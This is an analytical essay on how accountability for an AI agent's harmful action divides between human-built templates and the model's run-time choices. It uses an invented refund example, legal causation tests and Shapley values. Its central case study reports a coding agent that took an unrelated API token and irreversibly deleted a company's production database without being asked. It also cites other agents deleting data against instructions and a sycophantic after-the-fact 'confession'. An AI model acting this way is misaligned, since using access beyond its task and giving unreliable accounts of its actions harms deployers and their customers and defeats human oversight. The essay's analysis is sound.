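# Dividing accountability when an AI agent's action is part human template, part model choice

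## How people and a model jointly produce an agent's action

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps and acts on other systems. OpenAI's *A business leader’s guide to working with agents* describes an agent as having a model that plans and picks the next step, tools for gathering information or acting, and guardrails that people set. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and schedule meetings.

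People and a model usually produce an AI agent's action together. The *template* is everything people fix before the run, including the workflow, tools, permissions, standing instructions, default values and checks. The *model's choice* is everything the model settles during the run: which tool to call, when, and with what values. The combination sometimes does harm, as when a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in April 2026. A model has no money and no legal personality, so any accountability for the harm has to fall on people and companies. It is difficult to divide that accountability among them when part of the action came from a human template and part from a model that somebody else trained.

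### From a tool definition to a payment

A *tool call* is a structured request from the model that ordinary software then carries out. The example used throughout is an online shop that handles complaints with an agent. When the shop owes a customer money, the workflow calls `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`. The shop and its figures are invented, but the task is common. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, includes refunds among the things a tool might do.

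A person first writes a definition of the tool. The definition has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema, which formally lists the values the tool takes, called *arguments*, and the type of each. The schema can limit an argument to a few allowed values, such as "celsius" or "fahrenheit" for the unit in a weather tool. In the shop, somebody defined `order_id` as text and `amount` as a number with no upper limit.

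The shop's software then sends the model the definition, the complaint and the standing instructions. The model returns structured text containing the name of a tool and a value for each argument. *How tool use works*, the equivalent guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." In the example, the model returns `issue_refund` with the correct order number but an amount of 4,800 instead of the 48 the customer was due.

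Ordinary software now extracts the two values from the text and runs the function. The model can't see the function's code, only its schema and the result the software returns. The shop's code sends the instruction to a payment service along with a credential, a secret key that proves the sender's right to move the shop's money. Someone at the shop obtained that key and stored it there. Because the instruction and the key are both valid, the payment service pays out 4,800. The software reports success to the model, which then either calls another tool or writes the customer a closing message.

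Automatic checks run between the model's output and the payment, but they test the form of a value, not its size. The setting described in Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the tool name exists and that every argument has the right type, so a booking system that needs a whole number gets 2 and never "two". The numbers 48 and 4,800 both pass this test. The shop's programmers cannot write a ceiling into a strict schema for Claude, because Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists numerical limits such as a maximum as unsupported. Some of Anthropic's helper libraries remove such a limit from the schema, repeat it as plain text in the description, and check the model's response against it afterwards on the programmer's side. A programmer can also list the permitted numbers one by one, which works for one to ten airline passengers but hardly works for every sum a shop might refund. For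 Claude, then, a refund cap is in practice a line of ordinary code that a person has to write, and in the example nobody wrote it.

### How much the model fills in

Designers differ in how much they leave to the model. In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguished *workflows*, in which code written in advance determines the steps, from *agents* in a narrower sense, in which the model directs its own steps and use of tools. Many systems combine the two.

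The refund example lies near the fixed end. The code determines that a refund step comes next, and the model only supplies values. OpenAI lets programmers enforce this with a setting that makes the model call one named function. Even here, someone has decided which values the model supplies. OpenAI advises programmers not to have the model fill in arguments that the software already knows. In its example, which is also a refund, an earlier menu has already fixed the order number, so the programmer should define `submit_refund()` with no arguments and let the code supply the number. The same reasoning applies to the amount when the order record contains it. A shop that built its tool this way could still issue a refund it did not owe, but the model could not get the amount wrong.

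The model decides more when it picks from a list of tools. Under OpenAI's default setting, it may call no tool, one tool or several. If the shop's agent could also look up an order, send a voucher or pass the case to an employee, the model would decide whether to give a refund at all. People still write the list, and how they write it affects how well the model uses it. While building a coding agent for SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, Anthropic's engineers found that the model made mistakes with relative file paths, which give a file's location from the current folder, after the agent had moved to a different folder. They changed the tool to require the full path every time, and the mistakes stopped. This is one team's account of its own product and gives no error rates, but it is a clear case of a template change preventing the model from supplying a wrong argument.

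When the model has the most freedom, it writes a raw command. Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes the best-known version, in which the model writes a line of text for a shell, the program through which people control a computer by typing. The line might list some files or delete them. OpenAI has a counterpart that accepts any Python code. Such an action is not wholly the model's, even though the model wrote every character of the command, because the command is a small part of what happens.

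People at Anthropic wrote the interface, since the bash tool's schema is built into the model and programmers cannot change it. Other people chose the account that the shell runs under, which determines the files and passwords it can reach. Anthropic leaves the shell process, the time limit and the safety checks to whoever builds the application. It offers a sample check that allows only a short list of harmless commands, but calls it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes" and says the real control is isolation, which means running the whole session inside a sealed-off container or virtual machine. People also determined the command's consequences. A deletion command that would destroy nothing of value in an empty container destroys a company's records only because somebody wrote software that deletes on request and somebody kept the records where that account could reach them.

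People contribute to the agent's action at every point along the range, but in different ways. Their role shifts from determining each step near the fixed end to determining only what the agent can access near the free end.

### The parties

So far, "people" has referred to several different companies. The most useful list of them is in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026), a discussion paper on private law from Singapore's communications and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA convened a working group for it of more than twenty lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives, some of them from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The paper names seven parties, illustrated here with the refund example.

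| Party | Its part in an agent | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains and supplies the model | The company whose model produced 4,800 |
| Tool provider | Supplies an interface or service that the agent calls | The payment service behind `issue_refund` |
| Platform provider | Supplies a platform on which others build agents | The platform, if the builder used one |
| System provider | Builds the agent from a model, tools and instructions | Whoever wrote the workflow and left out the cap |
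| Deployer | Puts the agent to work for its own purposes | The shop |
| User | Gives the agent a particular task | The employee who hands it the complaint |
| Third party | Feels the effects from outside | Anyone else whom the wrong payment hurts |

IMDA offers these roles as archetypes, not legal definitions, and notes that one organisation may hold several. A shop that builds its own refund agent is both system provider and deployer. Anthropic is a model developer, but it also runs the code for a few tools, such as web search, which makes it a tool provider too. An annex to the paper, which the group treated as a working document, adds a role for companies that supply or operate the "orchestration layer", the software that routes a task from one step to the next.

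The annex describes what each party controls. A model developer controls training, safety testing and the limits built into the model, but not how users word their requests. A tool provider controls how the tool works and who can access it, but not when an agent calls it. Deployers typically set the permissions to read, write or delete. The division between the template and the model's choice therefore does not correspond to a division between two companies. In the refund example, the template may have three or four authors, and the model's output depends partly on a description that one of them wrote.

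### Explaining, blaming and paying

Suppose the 4,800 has gone out, the customer has disappeared with it, and someone at the shop asks who is responsible. The question can mean more than one thing, and an answer that is good for one meaning can be poor for another.

The question of why the payment went wrong may be a request for an explanation. The model produced a figure a hundred times too large, the tool accepted any figure, and the software paid without asking an employee. An explanation is good if it fits the evidence and identifies what would have had to be different for the payment to be correct. It can include every factor that contributed, and none of them has to be anyone's fault.

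Blame requires more than a causal contribution. The missing cap helps explain the payment whatever anyone thought at the time, but the engineer who left it out deserves blame only if a careful engineer in the same position would have included it. That depends on what the engineer knew, could foresee and had the power to change. IMDA's working group separated establishing the facts from assigning blame. It found that the facts are hard to establish in practice because of the cost, time and trade secrets involved, and that even when every fact is known, it may remain unclear who is to blame, or in what proportion.

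Who must pay depends on the law or a contract, and neither has to follow blame. Under negligence law, a defendant pays for failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, whoever caused the damage pays, however careful they were. The working group discussed a version in which the law would name one party, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the events, to compensate the victim first and recover the money from the others later, though that party might have done nothing wrong. The amounts that people pay or absorb must add up to the loss, whereas explanations and degrees of blame don't have to add up to a fixed total.

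An agent's action can have an explanation and cause losses without anyone being to blame. In a hypothetical case that the working group discussed, a user tells a personal assistant agent to ask her before it does anything drastic, and later has it sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The document with her details is unavailable and she is asleep, so the agent breaks into the cloud provider's servers to get it, exposing other people's data. The group considered the possibility that everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. If so, nobody deserves blame, but the cloud provider and the people whose data leaked still bear the loss unless some rule shifts it to someone else.

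These distinctions matter for any accident, but they are harder to keep clear when an action is part template and part model choice, because each company can point to the other's part. The shop can object that it asked for the sum due and that no employee typed 4,800. The model developer can reply that it never advised anyone to let a program send unlimited money based on one number. Both statements are true, and both can be part of the same explanation. But neither shows that the company making it took enough care, so neither is a sufficient reason for that company to escape blame or pay nothing.

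Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that providers and customers blame each other not only out of bad faith, but also because each lacks control over what the other contributed. Providers cannot anticipate how their customers will deploy an agent, so they resist accepting risks they cannot measure. Customers may be unable to tell whether an agent has a defect, and unable to change the agent if they find one.

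In practice, the stronger party often settles the matter in advance with a disclaimer that agents sometimes act unexpectedly and that the user is responsible for whatever they do. IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain relied on such a term, the burden would fall on end users, who are usually the least able to understand or avoid the risk. Gabison and Xian are more confident in contracts, and propose that providers and users divide potential liability between themselves once legislators and courts have clarified each party's initial rights. That seems sensible between two businesses of similar strength, but a contract ordinarily binds only those who signed it, so it cannot settle what the companies owe to an outsider harmed by the agent.

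## The PocketOS database deletion, part by part

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 a coding agent working for the company sent one request to its cloud provider, Railway, that deleted the live database in nine seconds, along with every recent backup the company could find. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long post that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put on X the next day, while the data was still missing. Railway replied a few days later with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. Both men had a company to defend, and Crane had already contacted lawyers, but their accounts agree on the main events and include the same command.

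Four companies had a part in the deletion. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere makes Cursor, the coding agent that ran the model, and so was the system provider. Railway supplied the interface the agent called, which made it a tool provider. PocketOS was the deployer, and its customers, the rental companies, were the outsiders who were affected.

### From a staging task to an outage

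The agent was working on what Crane calls a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that a key or password was not the one a service expected. By Crane's account, it then searched for an API token, a secret key that lets a program send requests to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Although nobody had asked for a deletion, it used the token to have Railway delete a volume, a unit of disk storage. The volume held production data, the live records that customers depended on.

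The agent made only one deletion request. The backups disappeared along with the database because Railway's software treated them as belonging to the volume. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) wrongly describes the agent as deleting the database and then the backups "for good measure".

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. The next morning drivers turned up to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers still had a billing record with the payment company Stripe but no account in the restored database.

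The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane wrote in his post on Saturday that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", and he called 23 April the day before it. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies a date of Saturday 25 April by calling Sunday 26 April the day after the incident. Leib probably mistook the day of the post for the day of the deletion.

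### Who wrote each part of the command

The model wrote a raw command for `curl`, a common program for sending web requests. It contained an address, a token and the instruction `volumeDelete` with the identifier of one volume. People had already determined most of what that command could do.

| Element | Who settled it |
|---|---|
| The address and the interface behind it | Railway |
| Immediate deletion, with no confirmation and no delay | Railway |
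| The kinds of token on offer and what each can reach | Railway |
| The creation of this token, with access to the whole account | PocketOS |
| The token's storage in a file the agent could read | PocketOS |
| The written rules against destructive acts | Cursor and PocketOS |
| The search for a token and the decision to delete | The model |
| The volume identifier | Railway's system assigned it; the model put it in the command |

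Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had called a "legacy endpoint", and Abdelwahab uses the same phrase. But the address the agent used looks like the ordinary way into Railway's public API, the interface for outside programs. Railway's documentation, in a copy from October 2025, gives the same address except that it ends in ".com" where the agent's ended in ".app". Railway was still directing programmers to the documented endpoint in August 2026. Railway has not explained what made the agent's endpoint a legacy one.

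Railway designed what happened at that address. Abdelwahab writes that the API carried out the request just as it would have if the request had come from a person's command line or an automatic deployment script. That is true, and most such interfaces work the same way, as the payment service did in the refund example. But he also concedes that Railway did not treat all deletions alike. Customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway's website for customers, had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once and the customer could not reverse it.

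PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says the company would never have stored it if anyone there had known it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab describes it as a long-lived token on a developer's machine, with the widest access Railway offers.

Crane attaches great weight to the written rules. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project settings, Cursor supplies standing instructions of its own, and Crane says that both safeguards failed. The only rule about destructive acts that he reproduces forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking changes to code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. A sensible reader would take the rule to cover worse acts than the examples it names, and a good model should too, but it is not the flat ban on destructive operations that Crane describes.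 He may have had broader rules that he did not print. He rightly concludes that all such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", because they were text for the model to take into account and no software enforced them by blocking the command.

The model took several steps that no person had chosen in advance. After it found the mismatch, it looked for another key, used one that PocketOS had made for a different purpose, and picked a deletion as the remedy. It could have stopped and reported the mismatch instead.

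### Whether a narrower token existed

Crane and Railway contradict each other most directly about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", with unlimited powers. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed". He lists account tokens, which reach everything; workspace tokens, which reach one workspace; project tokens, which can be limited to a single environment; and a login system that lets users grant permissions to outside applications.

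Crane was wrong about environments and resources. Railway's documentation from October 2025, six months before the deletion, already listed account, workspace and project tokens, and a project token gave access to only one environment in one project. He was right about operations, at least for these three token types, because none of them separated the power to change a domain from the power to delete a volume.

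PocketOS may not have been able to use a narrower token for the job it had in mind. In a support thread from about March 2026, *Railway CLI rejects newly created tokens for non-interactive CI auth*, a customer learned that project tokens worked only with deployment commands, and that some other commands needed an account or workspace token. Changing a domain may have been one of those other commands. Even if a project token would have worked, a web domain normally points to a live service, so PocketOS would presumably have needed a token for its production environment, where the volume was. A workspace token would also have reached the volume if PocketOS kept everything in one workspace.

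Railway's guidance also pointed towards the broad token. The October 2025 table recommended account tokens for "personal scripts, local development", which fits a developer managing domains from a laptop. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a customer posting as jjao had trouble with a workspace token around January 2026 and was told to use an account token instead. Until then jjao had not realised that workspace tokens were a separate kind. Abdelwahab admits that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. Narrower tokens existed, but neither side has shown that one of them would have done PocketOS's job and also stopped the deletion.

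### What people knew beforehand

Eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another Railway customer made much the same mistake. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) wrote that a database service had two conflicting volumes and that, while trying to fix this on 13 April, "I deleted the wrong one". The volume held production data, and the deletion was a `volumeDelete` request sent through the API. The customer asked whether Railway had any copy, even a low-level snapshot. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard, and that the API documentation contained the warning "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data."

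The forum dates that answer only by how many months ago it was posted. The employee must have written it after 13 April, and it describes the system as it was before Railway changed it in the last week of the month. Since the customer was asking for urgent help, and the employee mentions having already replied in a duplicate thread, the answer most likely came within a day or two, well before 24 April. At least one person at Railway therefore knew that a single API call could permanently delete a customer's live data, and that this had just happened. It is unclear whether anyone senior knew. By the customer's own account, a person picked the wrong volume on 13 April, which weakens one of Abdelwahab's explanations, that humans understand the difference between production and staging in a way that agents often do not.

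Railway had documented the weakness in the backups too. Railway's *Backups* lists the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", which Crane quotes in his post and calls buried, though a customer who read to the end of the page would have found it. After the incident, Cooper told ABC News that the improvements Railway was discussing with Crane were all already in development. He meant this as reassurance, but it also implies that Railway had seen the need for them.

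The risk on the agent's side was also known. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted data from a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, calling this "unacceptable". Crane lists earlier problems with Cursor itself. In December 2025, he writes, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. An agent had deleted files and shut down running programs after the user told it not to run anything. Crane compiled this list after the loss and does not say how much of it he knew before.

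Cooper said on the Latent Space podcast episode *Railway* that an agent let loose on live systems without safe ways to copy the data is "going to nuke your production database". He recorded the episode before 19 May 2026, but it is unclear whether that was before or after PocketOS's loss, so the remark isn't evidence that he foresaw the loss.

### Recovery and repairs

Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this on Sunday 26 April, according to Leib, though Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates his message 27 April, probably because of time zones. Crane and Cooper both say the restoration took thirty minutes once they were in contact. The recovery was apparently complete, so the lasting harm was the interruption and the emergency work, not the loss of three months of reservations that Crane had feared.

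His fear was reasonable, given what Railway had told other customers. Around mid-2025, a customer posting as nationwide asked in *Production Database Reset* whether engineers could reach an internal backup, and offered to pay for the effort. An employee replied that Railway was unable to recover the data. In August 2026, after the PocketOS case, Railway's automatic reply in *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore* (2026) read, "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions." Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not the customer sets up any backups, but customers evidently could not count on getting them.

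Railway made the main repair within days. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as dashboard deletions already did. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced the change: "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". Railway also delayed the deletion of backups. The same command from the agent would presumably still interrupt PocketOS's service today, but someone could undo the deletion the same afternoon.

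Crane had wanted a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to a person, but Railway chose an undo period instead. An undo period helps only if somebody notices in time, which is likely when a company's whole service has gone down. Crane also wanted tokens limited by operation. Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose a token, and by August 2026 Railway was advising them to "choose the narrowest token that does the job", but the table beneath that advice still listed the same three kinds. Crane's demand that backups be stored outside the volume also appears to have gone unmet, going by Railway's documentation. In August 2026, *Postgres backups restores* still carried the warning that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and added that backups do not protect against deletion of the volume itself.

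"Guardrails" in Abdelwahab's title refers partly to a product of that name, which lets an administrator forbid certain actions to other members of a team. When he wrote, it could restrict only the creation of public web domains and public network proxies, not the deletion of volumes.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent afterward why it had deleted the data. In a reply that reads like an admission of guilt, the agent said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it had been given. Crane presents the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing", and most of the press coverage quoted it.

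The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted. A person who confesses can at least try to remember, but the model produced its reply afterwards, as a plausible continuation of a conversation that already contained the deletion and a question from the owner of the lost data. Live Science makes this point and adds that studies have found agents to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to write what will please the user. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* likewise attributes the tone to chatbots' obsequiousness. One would expect a grovelling list of failures in that conversation whether or not it described what led to the command, and models' explanations of their own behaviour are generally unreliable. Crane has published neither the exact wording of his question nor the session log, so nobody outside the company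 can tell how much of the answer the question suggested.

Parts of the reply can still be useful as leads. A log would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation and whether anyone had asked for a deletion, but no log could directly confirm that the agent "guessed". The reply is also slightly inconsistent. One part gives a specific mistaken assumption, that the deletion would stay within staging, while another says the agent did not understand what it was doing. This matters because deleting data in the belief that it is test data is a different kind of error from deleting it without any idea of what it is.

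The reply may also have shaped the accounts that seem to support it. Crane writes that the agent decided to "fix" the mismatch by deleting a volume, and the reply also puts "fix" in quotation marks. Abdelwahab then writes that the agent thought deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something, but he cites no evidence of his own. Their apparent agreement about motive could come from a single text that the model wrote after the event. Jason Lemkin, the user in the Replit case, told Fortune that in hindsight he would not have relied on the agent's own report of what it had deleted.

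### What remains in dispute

The most important gap is that neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains where the model got the volume identifier or what it had seen about that volume. PocketOS's staging and production environments may have shared one volume, in which case the danger came from how people had set up the storage. Or there may have been two volumes, and the model passed the identifier of the wrong one, as antjanlaban had done. The agent's reply suggests the first possibility but, for the reasons above, can't establish which is true.

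It is also unclear whether any person had a chance to stop the command. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can block destructive commands, and its advice that humans should approve privileged operations. He doesn't say how PocketOS had set Cursor up, or whether Cursor asked anyone to approve this command. The public record doesn't rule out that Cursor's protection failed, that someone at PocketOS had switched it off, or that someone clicked "approve" without reading.

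Crane says the volume's backups were destroyed. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which implies that they survived. Railway's documentation supports Crane's account, but the quick recovery fits Abdelwahab's better. Railway has not said whether it restored PocketOS from the customer's own backups or from its offsite copies.

The accounts also disagree on when Railway's leadership got involved. In his post, Crane quotes a reply from Cooper, apparently sent soon after the deletion, that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", but later in the post he complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. After the recovery, Crane told ABC News that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out". If the restoration itself took half an hour, nobody has explained what took up the rest of the time between Friday afternoon and Sunday.

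Anysphere and Anthropic may have records of the session that would clear up some of this. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither outlet reported a reply. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company by the time the data had been recovered.

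## What each part caused

Lawyers usually begin with the *but-for test*. An event is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* that liability normally requires the defendant to be such a cause. The test does not depend on care or intention, so it applies to a missing line of code or a model's output as easily as to a person's action.

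In the refund example, the shop owed 48 and paid 4,800, so it lost 4,752. If there had been a sensible cap, say 100, the software would have refused the payment the model requested. The software would also have avoided the loss if the amount had been correct, because it would have paid 48 with or without a cap. The missing cap and the wrong amount are therefore both but-for causes of the loss.

The test gives only a yes or a no for each factor. Correcting either factor, including the missing cap, would have saved the whole 4,752, so the loss can't be divided into halves or any other shares caused by each.

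The test also counts many things as causes. The customer's complaint and the key stored on the shop's server were both but-for causes of the overpayment. In the PocketOS case, the token's power to delete volumes, its storage in a file the agent could read, and the model's decision to delete all seem to pass. Railway's immediate deletion passes for only some of the harm, because a delay would have shortened the outage but probably not prevented it. The test therefore gives a clear result only once the harm is specified.

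### When either error would have been enough

The but-for test fails when two errors would each have caused the damage alone. Suppose the shop also sells furniture, so a refund of 4,800 is sometimes correct and no sensible cap would have stopped this one. The template sets a minimum refund, and the code pays the larger of that minimum and the model's figure. Somebody meant to enter a minimum of 4.80 but typed 4,800. The model again supplies 4,800 instead of 48.

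If the model had supplied 48, the faulty minimum would have raised the payment to 4,800. If the minimum had been right, the model's figure would have gone through. Neither error is therefore a but-for cause of the loss, although correcting both would have prevented it. This is the *double-error case*, not the original *missing-cap case*.

In the classic legal version, two people carelessly light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have been enough. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, observe that the but-for test would excuse both people, which offends common sense. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of United States accident law, treats each person's carelessness as a cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright reaches the same result with the NESS test, under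 which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions. The faulty minimum, the payment code and the valid key were together sufficient for the loss, but the code and key alone were not, so the faulty minimum counts as a cause. The model's figure also counts, as a necessary element of a different sufficient set.

The problem could become common where several agents work together. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating such systems, warns that someone could spread a harmful act across agents that duplicate one another. Removing any single agent would then make almost no difference to the harm, so none of them would count as a cause under the but-for test.

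The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more general definition of an *actual cause*, which uses variables and equations to describe a situation. Let T be 1 if the template contains its fault, M be 1 if the model supplies the wrong amount, and L be 1 if the shop loses the money. In the missing-cap case, L is the smaller of T and M, so the loss requires both errors. In the double-error case, L is the larger of the two, so either error is enough. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the same pair of equations for a forest fire involving lightning and an arsonist's match.

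An event is an actual cause of a harm if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the harm both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other variables under which the harm depends on the event. Further restrictions rule out settings that would make a cause of something that played no part.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match may be a cause of the fire, but dropping a match and sneezing is not.

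In the missing-cap case, the loss already depends on each factor, so both are causes. In the double-error case, the loss would depend on the model's amount if the minimum had been right, so the amount is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the faulty minimum. Halpern's 2015 revision is stricter. It allows other variables to be held at their actual values, but not changed. Under that rule, the two errors together are the cause of the loss, and each is only part of that cause. Halpern sees an advantage in a definition that separates the two kinds of case, but accepts that a definition of causation can be shown to be useful, not proved right.

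The definition is most useful when one error takes effect before the other. Suppose a script applies the faulty minimum at midnight by topping up any smaller refund from that day. The model pays out 4,800 at noon, so the script has nothing to top up. Under the but-for test, the model's amount still isn't a cause of the loss, because the script would have raised a refund of 48 to 4,800. On Halpern's account, we hold fixed the fact that the script paid nothing and change the model's amount to 48. The loss then disappears, so the wrong amount is a cause. The faulty minimum isn't a cause, because holding facts fixed in this way never makes the loss depend on it.

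The same equation links the two errors to the loss whether the code applies the minimum at once or at midnight. A description distinguishes the two cases only if it includes a variable for what the script did. An investigator therefore needs a log of which code ran and when, and the answer depends partly on which variables they include.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend the definition to assign each event a degree of responsibility for the harm. The degree is 0 if the event is not a cause and 1/(k+1) if it is, where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the harm depends on that event. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so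 each winning voter's degree is 1.

In the missing-cap case, k is 0 for both factors, so the missing cap and the wrong amount each have a degree of 1. In the double-error case, the other error must be corrected first, so k is 1 for each error, and each has a degree of 1/2.

These numbers add up to 2 in the missing-cap case and to 11/6 in the election won 11–0, so they are not shares of a whole. They would also be a strange basis for accountability, because the degree for the model's error falls from 1 to 1/2 when someone at the shop makes a second, independent mistake. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American accident law normally does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because there was another, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

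The measure is useful under that name. A degree of 1 means that correcting that part alone would have prevented the harm. A degree of 1/2 means that one correction is not enough. If the shop in the double-error case switches to a more accurate model but doesn't change the minimum, the next customer will also receive 4,800.

### Shapley values and the number of parties

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, produces shares that add up to the whole. Ferey and Dehez apply it to accidents. For every possible group of parties, they work out the loss that would have occurred if only that group had acted wrongly. They then imagine the parties arriving one at a time, charge each for the loss its arrival adds, and average each party's charges over all possible orders.

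In the missing-cap case, the missing cap and the wrong amount can be added in either order. The first adds nothing and the second adds 4,752, so each averages 2,376, or half the loss. In the double-error case, the first error adds the full loss and the second adds nothing, so each again averages half.

Whether this answer is fair depends on who counts as a party. In the missing-cap case, the software also paid without asking an employee. Suppose the system provider left out the cap, and the shop decided that no employee needed to approve large refunds. Either safeguard would have stopped the payment. There are now three necessary factors, which can be added in six orders, and the loss occurs only when the last one is added. Each factor comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3, or 1,584. The human side's share has risen from 1/2 to 2/3, although nothing about the payment has changed.

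Splitting the human side in the double-error case has the opposite effect. Suppose the system provider typed the faulty minimum, the shop approved it without reading it, and it needed both steps to take effect. The wrong amount now adds the full loss unless both human errors come before it. They do in two of the six possible orders, so the wrong amount adds the full loss in the other four and gets 2/3, while each human error gets 1/6.

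| | Degree of responsibility of each factor | Human share, template's authors as one party | Human share, template's authors as two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-cap case | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double-error case | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Treating everyone who worked on the template as a single block would avoid this, but the system provider and the shop are separate companies, and each would object to paying for the other's mistake. The model's side may not be a single block either, because a human-written tool description helped shape the output. Whoever groups the parties decides much of the result before the calculation begins. Even if the parties agreed on a share for the wrong amount, they would still have to settle which company must answer for it, since the model cannot pay.

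### Chance and replay

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, although the example so far has treated the model's output as fixed. The same complaint might lead to a refund of 48 on one run and 4,800 on the next. This randomness hardly matters for a cap, which ordinary code enforces, but it matters a great deal for parts of a template that code doesn't enforce, such as a tool's description or a standing instruction. If PocketOS's written rules had plainly forbidden all destructive operations, the agent might or might not have obeyed, and we can only ask how likely it was to do so.

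An investigator can estimate such chances by *counterfactual replay*, which means restoring the state in which the run began, changing one part, running the agent many times, and comparing the results with those of an unchanged agent. Suppose the shop replays the complaint that led to the loss. With the original template, the agent overpays in 30 of 100 runs. With a limit on refunds, it overpays in 1 of 100, getting round the limit by issuing several smaller refunds. With samples of this size, the true rate could be from about 22% to 40% without the limit and up to about 5% with it. The difference is still much too large to be chance, so the limit prevents most overpayments of this kind with this model, and the shop has good reason to add it.

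The comparison needs the unchanged runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), a method for agent failures such as a wrongly issued refund, changes one step of a recorded run, lets the agent continue with its usual randomness, and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser rule and holds a step responsible if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. When outcomes vary by chance, this rule can blame a step that had no effect. If the later steps fail 30% of the time regardless of the replacement, three replacements will still produce at least one success about 97% of the time.

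For the same reason, replay cannot show what would have happened in the run that lost the shop its money. Even with the original template, 70 of the 100 runs were harmless, so a harmless rerun with the limit does not prove that the limit would have prevented the loss. The rates only describe how often runs of that kind cause harm.

Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a farmer's insecticide raises the neighbours' chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a neighbour catches one. A third of the people with colds would have stayed well without the spraying, but nobody can tell whether this neighbour is one of them. They define degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility given what one knows, assign the farmer 1/3, and suggest damages of $100 for a cold that costs $300.

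By the same reasoning, the limit would have prevented about 29 of every 30 overpayments, provided that it never causes one itself. The probability that its absence made a difference in the real run is therefore about 29/30, but this does not measure how much of the loss to attribute to the missing limit. In this example the log is better evidence than the statistics because it contains the figure 4,800, which a limit of 100 would have blocked. The only uncertainty is what the model would have tried next.

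A second replay shows why the results cannot serve as shares. Suppose the shop keeps the original template but uses a more accurate model, and overpayments fall from 30 to 2. Adding the limit prevented 29 overpayments and the better model prevented 28, for a total of 57 when there were only 30 to prevent. The counts overlap because most overpayments required both the missing limit and the model's error, so either change prevents them.

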